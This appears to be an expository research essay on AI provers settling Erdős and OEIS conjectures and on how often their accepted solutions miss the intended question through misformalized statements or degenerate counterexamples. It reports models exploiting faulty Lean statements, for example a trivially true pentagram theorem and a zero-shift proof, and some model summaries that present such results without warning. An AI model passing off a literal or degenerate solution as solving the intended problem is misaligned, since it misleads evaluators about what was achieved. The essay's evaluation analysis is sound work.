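| None | a = n + w + 1 and b = (n + w + 1)!/n! − 1, with w large enough | a!·b! = n!·(b + 1)!, which divides n!·(b + w + 1)! |
| a, b ≤ n | a = b = n | Both products are n!·n! |
| a, b ≤ n | b = n − 1, and a is a large divisor of n | The quotient is n/a |

According to the note, the authors no doubt had in mind a condition such as a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* instead requires, for all constants 0 < C < C′, a solution whose excess a + b − n lies between C log n and C′ log n. In each easy solution the excess is at least about εn, which is greater than C′ log n once n is large. Easy solutions with small n don't cover every choice of constants, because the excess is at least 1 and a small enough C′ therefore forces n to be large.

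Kevin Barreto solved the problem with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, which produced a Lean proof. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated it into ordinary mathematics and describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system autonomously. The solutions have b = n/2, while a exceeds n/2 by an amount of order log n. With n = 2m and k = a + b − n, the divisibility condition becomes:

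> the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m

For m = 3 and k = 2, the two numbers are 10 and 20, so the condition holds. For k = 1, it holds for every m. By the theorem, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, it holds for infinitely many m with k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Carl Pomerance studied similar questions in 2014, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* notes that k was fixed there, whereas here it grows with n. Pomerance has since shown that the 2014 methods also solve problem 728.

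We still don't know exactly which limit was intended, but it hardly matters for this solution. All the proposed limits hold for large n because a and b are both close to n/2 and the excess is of order log n. In contrast, Aristotle's proof for problem 124 works only under the easier of the two readings.

### Several meanings of density in problems 125 and 741

Problem 125 also goes back to the 1996 paper. Let A be the set of numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the set of numbers with only those digits in base 4. A + B is the set of all sums of one number from each. Problem 124 doesn't cover this pair of bases because 1/2 + 1/3 is only 5/6. In the older wording, preserved in Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #125*, the question is whether A + B has "positive density".

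The natural density of a set is the limit, as x grows, of the fraction of the positive integers up to x that belong to it, if that limit exists. The lower and upper densities are the smallest and largest values that this fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to as x grows. Both always exist, and a set can have positive lower density without having a natural density.

With natural density, the answer to problem 125 is no, and the proof is short. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest element of A below 243 is 121, and the largest element of B below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, and any sum that uses a larger element of A or B is at least 243, so A + B contains nothing from 207 to 242. Infinitely many such pairs exist, with ratios as close to 1 as we like. For X near such a pair, A + B has practically no elements between 5X/6 and X. If A + B had natural density δ,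 it would have about 5δX/6 elements up to 5X/6 and about δX up to X. These two counts are almost the same, so δ would have to be 0.

Finding the lower density takes more work, because the share could fluctuate without approaching 0. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent proved by induction that the lower density is 0, using near-coincidences between powers of 3 and 4. This result also answers the question for natural density, but the upper density could still be positive.

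Problem 741(i) is whether every set A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density. The version with upper density has both a weaker assumption and a weaker conclusion than the one with natural density, so neither version implies the other. After the site adopted upper density, the agent had to find another proof, which showed that such a split always exists.

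### Real and complex functions in Green's problem 57

Problem 57 on Ben Green's list is to determine whether two spaces of functions with a certain quadratic structure on an abelian group are equal. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green told the team that the intended challenge was the complex-valued case.

The agent couldn't settle that case immediately. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on the cyclic group with three elements, along with a linear functional that separates the two spaces. The team formalized the claim that this counterexample disproves the intended conjecture, and the agent proved it. Green's answer had reopened the problem for a while, because the solution to the real-valued version did not settle the intended conjecture.

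### Evidence of what the author meant

The original paper is usually the best place to start when working out which question was intended. In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996) began from a known result about sums of numbers aˢbᵗ, where a and b have no common factor and the exponents s and t can start from any values. They then considered the analogous question for powers of several bases. Excluding small powers was therefore part of the subject from the beginning, which supports the harder version of problem 124 as the intended one.

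A paper by the person who posed a problem can also mislead. For problem 75, Erdős included the condition on the number of vertices in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in one of two papers from 1995. The other 1995 paper omits the condition and matches the website, so a reviewer who checked only that paper would not have noticed the error. It is safer to compare every paper in which the problem appears, especially those with coauthors.

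Even then, a later version may be a new question rather than a mistake. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have intended the hard version of problem 124 in the 1997 statement and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. Erdős could not correct either collection, because both came out after his death in September 1996.

According to Google DeepMind's page, Burr and colleagues proved that every sufficiently large integer can be written in the required way with bases 3, 4 and 7. If they had allowed the number 1, Brown's criterion would have proved this for every positive integer in a few lines. It would be odd to publish the weaker statement as a theorem, so they probably had the harder version in mind, which excludes 1. *New examples of complete sets* (2015) is further evidence that mathematicians worked on the harder version. It treats the conjecture as a question about sets of powers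 from which one may remove any finite subset, and reports that the conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved, though a related theorem could be proved.

The evidence is even stronger for problem 75. Feng and colleagues found that the 1982 paper already contained essentially the same argument as the model's, which uses a shift graph, so there was little reason for the paper to ask the question without the condition on the number of vertices.

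The lack of a partial result is harder to interpret. Bloom found it strange that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument for problem 124, and took this as weak evidence that its authors had missed the argument. If they had, Erdős may have believed in 1997 that the easy version was difficult, and meant exactly what he wrote.

Later papers can also repeat an ambiguity. *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (Hasler and Melfi, 2024) uses the phrase "positive asymptotic density" to state the conjecture behind problem 125. This usually means natural density, and under that reading the gaps in A + B give a short disproof, but some authors use the term for lower density.

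In problem 728, the triviality of the literal question is strong evidence that it wasn't the intended one, since nobody would knowingly ask a question that a = b = n answers. The evidence is weaker in problem 124, because good mathematicians do overlook short arguments. Triviality was not a clue in problem 75, where the literal question is non-trivial and Aletheia's solution relied on a theorem from 2020. A difficult proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the question was the intended one. Feng and colleagues remark that the flaw was more obvious in problem 124 because its solution was a trivial reduction to known work.

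A small counterexample doesn't show that the question was wrong. For example, the group with three elements disproves the version of problem 57 that Green had confirmed.

A prize suggests that the proposer expected the problem to be hard. Erdős's $500 for problem 1 makes little sense for the sharp bound that {3, 5, 6, 7} refutes. But the same reasoning would have led a reviewer to reject a correct solution to a $1,000 Erdős problem, which Alexeev and Mixon resolved in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025). A Sidon set is a set of integers whose pairwise differences are all distinct, and Erdős conjectured that every finite one extends to a finite perfect difference set, in which every nonzero remainder for some modulus occurs exactly once as a difference. The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. Erdős posed this problem in over a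 dozen papers across two decades, which is better evidence than the prize that he meant the conjecture as stated, because an accidental omission is unlikely to survive that many restatements.

The author's reply can quickly settle what a question was meant to ask, as Green's did. Asking before the search starts is still worthwhile, because an author who has seen a solution may say what they would now like to know rather than what they originally meant. For the Erdős problems, reviewers have to rely on the papers and sometimes on coauthors' memories.

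## How often accepted solutions miss the question

Only one of four large evaluations of AI systems on open conjectures reports how many correct solutions missed the intended question. Mathematicians in that study found that 50 of the 63 correct solutions missed it, and better instructions might have prevented most of these misses. The solutions in that study and one other were written in ordinary mathematical prose, while the remaining two studies required Lean proofs.

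### Two studies of solutions in prose

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own answers with a language model, and 212 answers came back as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these and reached a definite verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
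| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The remaining 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

In most of the 50, Aletheia misread a technical term. Bloom's site lays out its conventions, but the team hadn't given them to Aletheia, which often picked a different standard meaning. One such term is "convolution". For the set of all positive integers, additive convolution counts the ways to write n as a sum a + b, and Dirichlet convolution counts the ways to write n as a product ab. The additive count is n − 1, which tends to infinity, while the Dirichlet count is 2 at every prime, so whether the count tends to infinity depends on which kind is meant. The rest came from omissions or copying errors on the site or in Erdős's own papers, as with problem 75.

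The figure of 50 is a poor estimate of how often the problems themselves are misstated, because an agent that knew the site's definitions would probably have misread fewer of them.

The grades are also somewhat uncertain. Most of the graders weren't specialists in the relevant area, and in the first round the graders put speed ahead of precision. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step was not rigorous enough, and they never reached agreement.

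Nine of the 13 successes were on problems that already had solutions in the literature. The number of apparently new solutions was once nine, but it fell to four as the team and outside experts found earlier work.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took a random sample instead of a famous list. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. They picked 200 papers at random, then one conjecture from each. Three OpenAI models worked in sequence, each trying only the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved:

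| Model | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 70 | 55 |

No expert verified these 125 answers. A new instance of the model that had written each answer reviewed it, and 84 percent passed.

Another instance of the same model then judged whether the conjecture might implicitly exclude the counterexample. According to Jenne and colleagues, it attributed "a significant portion" of the counterexamples from the first two passes to imprecise wording. In one case it concluded that the conjecture had left out a standard geometric hypothesis. Jenne and colleagues had noticed the same problem when they read the answers themselves. One model gave the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory, and another gave a graph with a single vertex.

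These ratings don't reliably measure how often accepted solutions miss the question. The people who posed the conjectures didn't take part in the rating, and a model reviewing its own work can repeat its earlier mistakes. The model was also asked only whether an implicit exclusion was plausible, which is a low bar.

The solvers' prompts had specified the authors' intended interpretation, so that instruction alone doesn't prevent edge cases. Missing context may explain some of them. In the second and third passes, the models received only the conjecture and extracts from the paper, and Jenne and colleagues found it hard to extract every assumption reliably. But the models had the whole paper in the first pass, which still produced 49 of the 70 counterexamples.

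### Two studies of solutions in Lean

Requiring Lean proofs removes the largest category in the Aletheia study, the 137 flawed arguments. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that some of their agent's failed attempts relied on invented "known results". Such an argument might have persuaded a reader in prose, but in Lean the missing lemma left the proof incomplete.

Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures contained at the time, and it settled nine. After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the statement matched the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom later worked out what the nine results meant for the problems themselves:

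| Problem | What the agent settled | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem | Solved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved | Solved |
| 741 | Both parts, but part (i) only for two of three meanings of "density" | Marked as solved |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

For problem 26, disproving the weaker claim also disproves the stronger one. The nine statements therefore belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously solved. The difference comes from counting parts and variants separately, not from misformalizations.

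The same agent attempted the 492 OEIS conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues report 44 that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven. It is unclear from this wording whether the review rejected any others, so the 44 can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Adamczewski then gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models, without reviewing the statements again. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30 percent. GPT-5.5 settled 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. Some of the 147 probably rest on faulty statements, while the earlier 44 had passed a human review, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, more than 100 of the 147 would have to be faulty to bring the count down to 44.

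Disproofs appear to be concentrated among the cheaper results. Claude Opus 4.8, run on the full set of conjectures, and Claude Fable 5, run on a random subset of 100, settled 153 between them. Adamczewski lists the 100 that cost the most to settle, of which 76 were proved and 24 disproved. On the random subset, however, roughly half of each model's results were disproofs. If the proportion is similar across all 153, about 70 are disproofs, including most of the 53 cheapest results.

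### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Attempted | Form | Result | Who compared it with the intended question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems | Prose | 63 correct, 13 as intended | Mathematicians |
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 conjectures from preprints | Prose | 125 proposed solutions | A language model, for counterexamples |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements | Lean | 9 settled | Experts on the team |
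| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | Lean | 44 settled | Human reviewers |
| Adamczewski | The same 492 | Lean | 147 settled | Nobody before scoring |

The "Result" column counts different things. The 63 are answers that mathematicians judged correct, the 125 are answers no person has verified, and the 9, 44 and 147 are machine-checked proofs that received different amounts of review. Adding them would also count some work twice, because two rows concern the same OEIS statements and two others draw on the same list of Erdős problems.

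The collections also differ in how well their statements suit an automated prover. Gemini had picked the OEIS conjectures partly because they suited one, whereas a conjecture from a preprint may depend on definitions and assumptions from many pages earlier.

The rates also go out of date quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 Erdős problems; four solved none and the fifth solved two within the budget. According to their benchmark page, OpenAI's October 2026 release then solved many of the 68.

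### Why search finds faulty statements first

A faulty statement is often much easier to settle than the conjecture it was meant to express. A missing hypothesis tends to make a universal claim false in some degenerate case, while a default value can make a claim trivially true. If evaluators accepted only proofs, a statement that was false by mistake would stay unsolved, and nobody would have a reason to examine it. When they also accept disproofs, either kind of fault gives the prover an easy solution. The prover stops once the checker accepts its answer, so it never attempts the intended question.

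Faulty statements can therefore make up a far larger share of the solved problems than of the whole collection. The Aletheia results show the same effect for misread questions. The 50 misread problems were only 7 percent of the 700, but they made up 79 percent of the correct solutions because Aletheia solved so few of the others. Suppose a stronger agent had misread the same 50 and solved 30 percent of the other 650 as intended. It would have had 195 real successes, and the misread problems would have made up only about 20 percent of its correct solutions. The share of faulty statements among solved problems is thus highest when the prover is weak relative to the problems it is given.

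The order of the results fits this account. In OpenConjecture, counterexamples made up 60 percent of the solutions in the first pass, 58 percent in the second and 35 percent in the third. But correctly stated conjectures can produce the same pattern, because a false one with a small counterexample is also easy to settle. In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments, the cheapest success, at $47, was a genuine disproof of problem 74.

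Bloom selected or reviewed every statement in their benchmark, and none of the five models found a quick way to settle any of the 68. If several had contained an easily exploited fault, at least one model would probably have found it, so the low scores are mild evidence that the statements are free of such faults.

Adamczewski argues that misformalizations are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another, so OEIS Open can still compare models even if some statements are wrong. This is plausible for faults that every model finds. Ten such faults would add about two percentage points to each score and leave the differences unchanged, but the absolute scores would overstate how many of the intended conjectures the models can settle.

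### Low cost as a warning sign

On the SeqFan mailing list, Adamczewski recommended scepticism towards any OEIS conjecture settled for less than $5. The evidence was thin. Readers had just found two misformalizations, which models had settled for $1 and for less than $1. Adamczewski also had a "vague impression" that most results above a few dollars were correctly formalized.

Adamczewski's list of costs gives a rough test of this rule. At least 68 of the 153 results cost less than $5, so the rule would flag about 44 percent of them. One of the flagged results is clearly faulty. Neil Sloane, who founded the OEIS, had conjectured that one sequence, shifted by some number of places, matches another shown in a figure in a paper by Zhang. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof, which cost $3, only had to use a shift of zero.

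Other cheap results look sound. One conjecture was that there is an arithmetic progression of 150 numbers greater than 1, with a common difference d of at most 2025, in which the prime factors of each number all end in the same digit. If neither 11 nor 13 divides d, then one of the first 143 terms is a multiple of 143 = 11 × 13, and 11 and 13 end in different digits. So 11 or 13 must divide d. Similar arguments show that 2, 3, 5 and 7 must all divide d, so d is at least 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310, which is over the limit of 2025. This disproof cost $4 and works for the conjecture as the list describes it.

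The rule also misses faulty statements. Scott Shannon and Sloane conjectured a formula a(n) for the largest number of regions into which n regular pentagrams can divide the plane, whatever their positions and sizes. The Lean version contained no geometry. In outline, it replaced each arrangement of pentagrams by a natural number C:

```
def regions (n C : ℕ) : ℕ := min C (a n)

theorem maximum (n : ℕ) : sSup (Set.range (regions n)) = a n
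```

The smaller of C and a(n) can't exceed a(n), and it equals a(n) when C = a(n), so the theorem is true whatever formula a(n) stands for. Its proof cost $10, twice the threshold. Both this fault and the one in Sloane's conjecture led to proofs, so a reviewer who checked only the disproofs would have missed both.

One run found the disproof for sequence A379240, one of the misformalizations behind the rule, for less than $1. The list gives $6 for a disproof of what appears to be the same conjecture, so whether the rule flags a faulty statement can depend on the run.

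A dollar threshold doesn't carry over to other evaluations either. The median attempt in OpenConjecture cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass, so a $5 rule would flag most of the results. The same rule would flag none of Adamczewski and Bloom's successes, which cost between $47 and $1,384. A reviewer can learn more by comparing a result with the same model's other results on the same collection, and by asking whether earlier serious attempts at the conjecture had failed.

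Even an expensive refutation of an accurately stated conjecture can leave the asymptotic claim open. Two disproofs of conjectures by Zhi-Wei Sun each give only one exception. Sun conjectured in 2018 that every integer above 1 is the sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of the form (2c + 1 choose c). A model showed for $7 that 800,322,180 is not such a sum. Another of Sun's conjectures lists the only values of n for which 2n − 1 is not the sum of a certain kind of prime, a power of two and seven times a power of two. A model found another exception, n = 716,993,899, for $13.

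### Short proofs and the models' own notes

A very short proof is suspicious for much the same reason as a cheap one. The disproof at n = 0 and the proof with a shift of zero each need only one idea. But the length of a proof doesn't reflect how long the search for it took. For positive integers k and s, Sun considered the sum of 1/(d + k)ˢ over all divisors d of n, and conjectured that different values of n always give different fractional parts. With k = 31 and s = 1, two values of n give the same sum:

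- n = 5: 1/32 + 1/36 = 17/288
- n = 1829 = 31 × 59: 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860 = 17/288

The disproof cost $25, though anyone can check it by hand. It refutes the conjecture as stated for all k and s, but it doesn't address k = 1, the case the OEIS sequence is about.

A long proof can also be about a single number. Sun also conjectured that only n = 1, 4 and 6 have exactly one representation of a certain form. The $41 disproof uses a prime-counting program to show that n = 51,156 also has exactly one. Most of the formal work goes into certifying this calculation, which includes proving that the program is correct.

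In OpenConjecture, the six counterexamples from the third pass were longer than those from the first two. A model rated five of the six as nontrivial modifications of known examples, and about 60 percent of the earlier ones as examples any specialist would try. This is only indirect evidence about length, because the third pass used a stronger model on conjectures that two other models had failed to settle.

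Jenne and colleagues noticed that some of the models' answers had a paragraph headed "Scope", which explained that the counterexample refutes the conjecture "exactly as stated". Many of these answers also included suggested amendments that would exclude the counterexample. One model called its single-vertex graph a "literal counterexample".

The phrase "exactly as stated" is by itself weak evidence that a solution misses the question, since it also applies to counterexamples the authors would accept. A reviewer can learn more from the suggested amendments. If excluding one degenerate object would rescue the conjecture, the authors may have forgotten to exclude it.

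A missing note is not reassuring, especially if the prompt never mentioned the intended question, as in OEIS Open. The model-written summary of its accepted proofs describes the pentagram proof as "definitional rather than a geometric upper-bound argument", which reveals a fault that the $5 rule misses. For A379240, the summary presents the disproof without any such warning, and the rule doesn't flag it either because it cost $6. Karttunen, who had posed the conjecture, noticed the error.

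## Whether a conjecture may be amended after a refutation

After a counterexample at n = 1, most mathematicians would restrict the conjecture to n ≥ 2 and carry on working on it. Someone whose prover found the counterexample might object that the problem is already solved and that the mathematicians have switched to a different one. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. The problem is its published statement.
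2. The certificate proves the negation of that statement.
3. Anyone who proves the negation of a problem's statement has solved the problem.

If all three premises are true, the problem is solved, however small the counterexample. The first premise is much easier to doubt than the other two. The second holds whenever the formal statement is an accurate translation, and the third is the usual convention for conjectures.

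### Whether a problem is its published statement

The advantages of a fixed wording are that everyone can read it and that it existed before the solution did. If the problem were whatever its author had in mind, the author could reject an unwelcome answer by claiming to have meant something else. If the author had died, nobody could be sure of having solved it.

Mathematicians still tend to consider what a problem was meant to ask, beyond its literal wording. When the proof for problem 124 appeared, Buzzard wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that one of the "basic boxes" to tick was whether the Lean statement faithfully represents Erdős's idea.

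Erdős problem 488 is hard to reconcile with the first premise. Let A be a finite set of positive integers and B the set of all their multiples. The question is whether, for any n at least as large as the biggest member of A and any m greater than n, the share of numbers up to m that belong to B is less than twice the share up to n. No constant below 2 would work. If A contains only the number a, then B has one element up to 2a − 1 and two up to 2a, so the share grows by a factor of 2 − 1/a, which approaches 2 as a grows.

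According to *Problem #488*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site, Erdős's 1961 version has "does not divide" where the current wording has "divides". This leaves more than one way to define B. The first line below is the condition for n to belong to B in the current wording, and the other two are possible readings of the 1961 version:

```
∃ a ∈ A, a ∣ n
∃ a ∈ A, ¬ a ∣ n
∀ a ∈ A, ¬ a ∣ n
```

The claim is nearly trivial with the second line, because unless A is empty or {1}, B contains at least half of the numbers up to any n, so twice its share is at least 1. Cambie showed that the claim is false with the third line by taking A to be all the primes up to n, and m = 2n. For n = 10, the only number up to 10 not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 is 1, a share of 1/10. Up to 20, the numbers are 1, 11, 13, 17 and 19, a share of 1/4, which is more than twice as large. As n grows, the two shares are 1/n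 and about 1/(2 log n), so their ratio grows without limit. Alexeev and Aristotle found further counterexamples.

The entry now uses "divides", as Erdős did in 1966, and treats the 1961 wording as a probable typo. Anyone who accepts the first premise strictly has to say that Erdős posed two different problems and that Cambie solved one of them, but few people would describe a misprint that way.

The corrected wording also has an edge case. The empty set is finite and has no multiples, so the inequality becomes 0 < 0 when A is empty. Readers will assume that A is nonempty, since max(A) is otherwise undefined, but a Lean version that gave the empty set a default maximum of 0 would be false.

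A more cautious first premise is that a problem is its published statement unless the author or an independent source gives good reason to think otherwise. The argument then works for Sun's conjecture about squares and binomial coefficients, because Sun cannot have meant to exclude 800,322,180 without knowing about it. It fails for the 1961 version of problem 488. For problem 124, it shows that Aristotle solved one of two questions Erdős published, which is how Bloom described the result.

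### Moving the goalposts

Rewording a problem just after a machine has solved it can look like unfairly changing what counts as a solution. If curators answered every unwelcome solution by saying that they had meant something harder, no prover could succeed. The suspicion is reasonable, because many short proofs look trivial once found. Bloom called the solution of problem 124 easy "in hindsight" and acknowledged that he had never tried the problem himself, but had only written it on the site and moved on.

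Bloom also argued that it meant little that the problem had been open for thirty years. Erdős had posed the easy version in two fairly obscure collections, and Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. This is a reason to be modest about the achievement, but it does not affect which question the proof answers.

Mathematicians were amending false conjectures long before machines could refute them. Erdős problem 691 concerns a sequence n₁ < n₂ < … and, for each k, the block of integers from nₖ to (1 + k^(−β))·nₖ. Erdős was certain that β has a threshold below which almost all integers are multiples of some number in the blocks, and above which this no longer holds.

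Gérald Tenenbaum pointed out in 1996 that this is false as written. Integers with a divisor between n and 2n become rare as n grows, so if the blocks lie far enough out and far enough apart, their multiples never include almost all integers, whatever β is. Tenenbaum understood from discussions with Erdős that the ratio of each nₖ to the one before was meant to stay between two fixed bounds. With that condition, he proved the conjecture and found the threshold, log 2, or about 0.69. It would have been a poor outcome if the refutation had closed the problem.

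The objection is right that people may reword problems selectively, when they dislike the solver or the answer. An amendment is much easier to defend if the evidence for it predates the solution. For problem 124, the harder version appeared in 1996, a year before the easy one and 29 years before Aristotle's proof. For problem 488, the evidence is from 1966. Whoever amends a problem should also keep the old version on record, with credit for its solution, so that readers can judge the change.

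In an evaluation, the best time to choose between versions of a problem is before any model runs. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for problems that contained several candidate questions, and they "usually, but not always" chose the hardest. If they had made the same choices after seeing solutions to the easier questions, it would have been hard to tell whether they were following the spirit of a problem or favoring questions that machines can't solve.

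Some of the disagreement comes from insisting that a problem is either solved or unsolved. Joseph Myers argued in the discussion of problem 124 that there is no clear division between the two. One of his examples is a problem that is much easier as literally stated than intended, but that somebody can reformulate to keep the original idea and rule out the easy argument.

### Lakatos's polyhedra

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (published as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976) is about what mathematicians do with a conjecture after someone finds a counterexample. It is a dialogue between a teacher and students about Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

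The teacher presents Cauchy's proof, which starts by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. Drawing diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle doesn't change V − E + F, since each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The triangles are then removed one at a time from the outside, in an order that also leaves V − E + F unchanged. The last triangle has V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the face removed at the start brings the total to 2.

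A student then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F is 4. Another student, Gamma, concludes that the conjecture is false and should be dropped. Lakatos calls this surrender, and it is essentially the view that a refutation at n = 1 closes the problem. The other students and the teacher try to keep the conjecture in some form.

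*Monster-barring* means redefining a term so that the counterexample no longer counts. Delta insists that a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Delta then changes the definition again to exclude the next counterexample, two tetrahedra that share an edge. For a conjecture about n, the equivalent is to say that n = 1 was never a genuine case, because "for all n" means "for all large n" in this field. This reply is fair if the convention is older than the counterexample, as it was for readers of Green's problem 58, but it is no better than Delta's definitions if nobody had heard of the convention before.

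*Exception-barring* restricts the claim without changing the definitions. One form excludes the known exceptions, such as by limiting Euler's formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Lakatos objects that nobody can be sure the list of exceptions is complete. Restricting a conjecture to n ≥ 2 has the same weakness. In Green's problem, excluding N = 1 would not be enough, because the literal statement also fails at N = 4.

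The other form of exception-barring restricts the conjecture to a domain considered safe, such as convex polyhedra. This can exclude cases where the conjecture holds. Replacing one face of a cube with a shallow pyramid that points inwards makes the cube non-convex, but V − E + F is still 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. Adding "for sufficiently large n" is a restriction of this kind. No finite number of exceptions can then refute the conjecture, but it also implies nothing about any particular n.

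*Lemma-incorporation* uses the proof to find the right condition. The hollow cube violates the first step, because the rest of it can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. The teacher therefore makes this step a condition of the theorem. The same condition excludes a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame, for which V − E + F is 0. It also gives a reason for both exclusions, which a list of exceptions does not.

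The threshold N₀ in Sawhney's theorem on problem 848 is a condition of this kind, and the theorem also has a stronger conclusion. For large N, even a set slightly smaller than the maximum must consist entirely of numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25, or entirely of numbers that leave remainder 18. But a condition taken from a proof may reflect a limitation of the method, and the original claim could easily be true for every N.

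### When "sufficiently large" is principled

An open conjecture has no proof from which to take a condition for amending it. The closest substitute is the reason people believed it. Restricting the conjecture to large n is principled if that reason was already about large n.

The invented conjecture about a prime between n² and n² + n meets this standard. Near n², roughly one number in 2 log n is prime, so an interval of length n should contain about n/(2 log n) primes. For n = 100 the estimate is 10.9, and there are 11 primes between 10,000 and 10,100. The estimate grows without limit as n does, which makes an empty interval increasingly unlikely. At n = 1 the estimate is undefined, because log 1 = 0. Restricting the conjecture to large n therefore keeps everything that made it plausible. Gowers notes that mathematicians are more inclined to speak of a counterexample when it disproves something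 they had good reason to believe, and nobody had a good reason to expect a prime between 1 and 2.

The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n ≥ 0 is true for the first forty values of n but fails at n = 40, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 41². Somebody could amend the claim to cover only sufficiently large n, but the forty small cases were the whole reason for believing it, and the amendment excludes them. The amended claim is also false, because n² + n + 41 is divisible by 41 whenever n is.

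It also matters which variable makes the statement difficult. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, an article about Gowers's blog post, describes a counterexample as one object for which a general claim fails. Gowers thinks the notion is less simple. Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes and Gluskin's on distant normed spaces have almost the same logical form, but mathematicians regard the first as a general theorem and the second as an example. Vinogradov's three primes must add up to exactly n, whereas two spaces of dimension n are easy to find but hard to get far apart. Gowers suggests looking for the first "interesting" variable in a statement, and calls the threshold N in Vinogradov's theorem "a sort of afterthought".

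Adding "for sufficiently large n" to the conjecture about primes introduces an N of this kind. A proof of the amended version must still show that the interval contains a prime for an arbitrary large n, so the hard part is unchanged. In Waring's problem, however, the small exceptions 23 and 239 determine the answer for all positive integers, so adding "sufficiently large" would change the question.

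Gowers was discussing the word "counterexample", not when to amend a conjecture. He also considers "what interests us" a slightly vague criterion. For most of the claims about n discussed here, though, it is fairly clear where the difficulty lies.

### A repair test

These considerations suggest a test for refutations. A refutation passes if its argument still refutes the claim after the smallest natural amendment that removes the counterexample.

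In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. If a formalizer wrote n ≥ 1 instead, a prover would refute the statement immediately, because 1 has no prime factors and zero is even. This refutation fails the test because it does not apply to the natural amendment, n ≥ 2, which is what Pólya wrote.

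C. B. Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture in 1958 with an argument that gives exceptions for arbitrarily large n, so the refutation still holds if the conjecture is restricted to sufficiently large n. Haselgrove did not exhibit a specific exception. Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest, 906,150,257, in 1980. A certificate for that number alone would also refute the original conjecture, and anyone with a computer could check it, but it would not refute the restricted version.

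Other amendments add a missing condition. In Erdős problem 26, Erdős and Tenenbaum asked whether, for every infinite sequence of positive integers, one can add some fixed k ≥ 1 to every term so that almost all integers are divisible by at least one of the new terms. The powers 10, 100, 1000, … are a simple counterexample. After adding k, the terms are at least 11, 101, 1001, …, so their multiples make up at most 1/11 + 1/101 + 1/1001 + …, or about a tenth, of the integers.

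The natural amendment is to require that the reciprocals of the sequence have an infinite sum, which excludes the powers of 10 and all other sequences that sparse. It is strange that the question didn't exclude them, since a theorem Erdős had proved with Harold Davenport more than forty years earlier implies that they cannot work. Imre Ruzsa found a more ingenious counterexample, and Wouter van Doorn has explained how to modify it to meet the amended requirement.

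GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 rules out the two obvious amendments, lowering the constant and restricting the claim to large n, because it covers every positive constant at arbitrarily large n.

The test can give the wrong result if the reviewer tries the wrong amendments, as problem 488 shows. Cambie's counterexample to the 1961 version still works if n is restricted to large values or if 2 is replaced with any other constant. A reviewer who tried only these changes would conclude that it passes the test. The smallest amendment that removes the counterexample is to correct one symbol. To find that amendment, the reviewer has to look at Erdős's other papers as well as the counterexample.

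A refutation that took a great deal of work can also fail against the amended conjecture. The solution to the stronger form of problem 75 used a shift graph with more vertices than Erdős had intended, and it no longer works once the condition on the number of vertices is restored. The test is whether an argument applies to the amended question, however hard the argument was to find.

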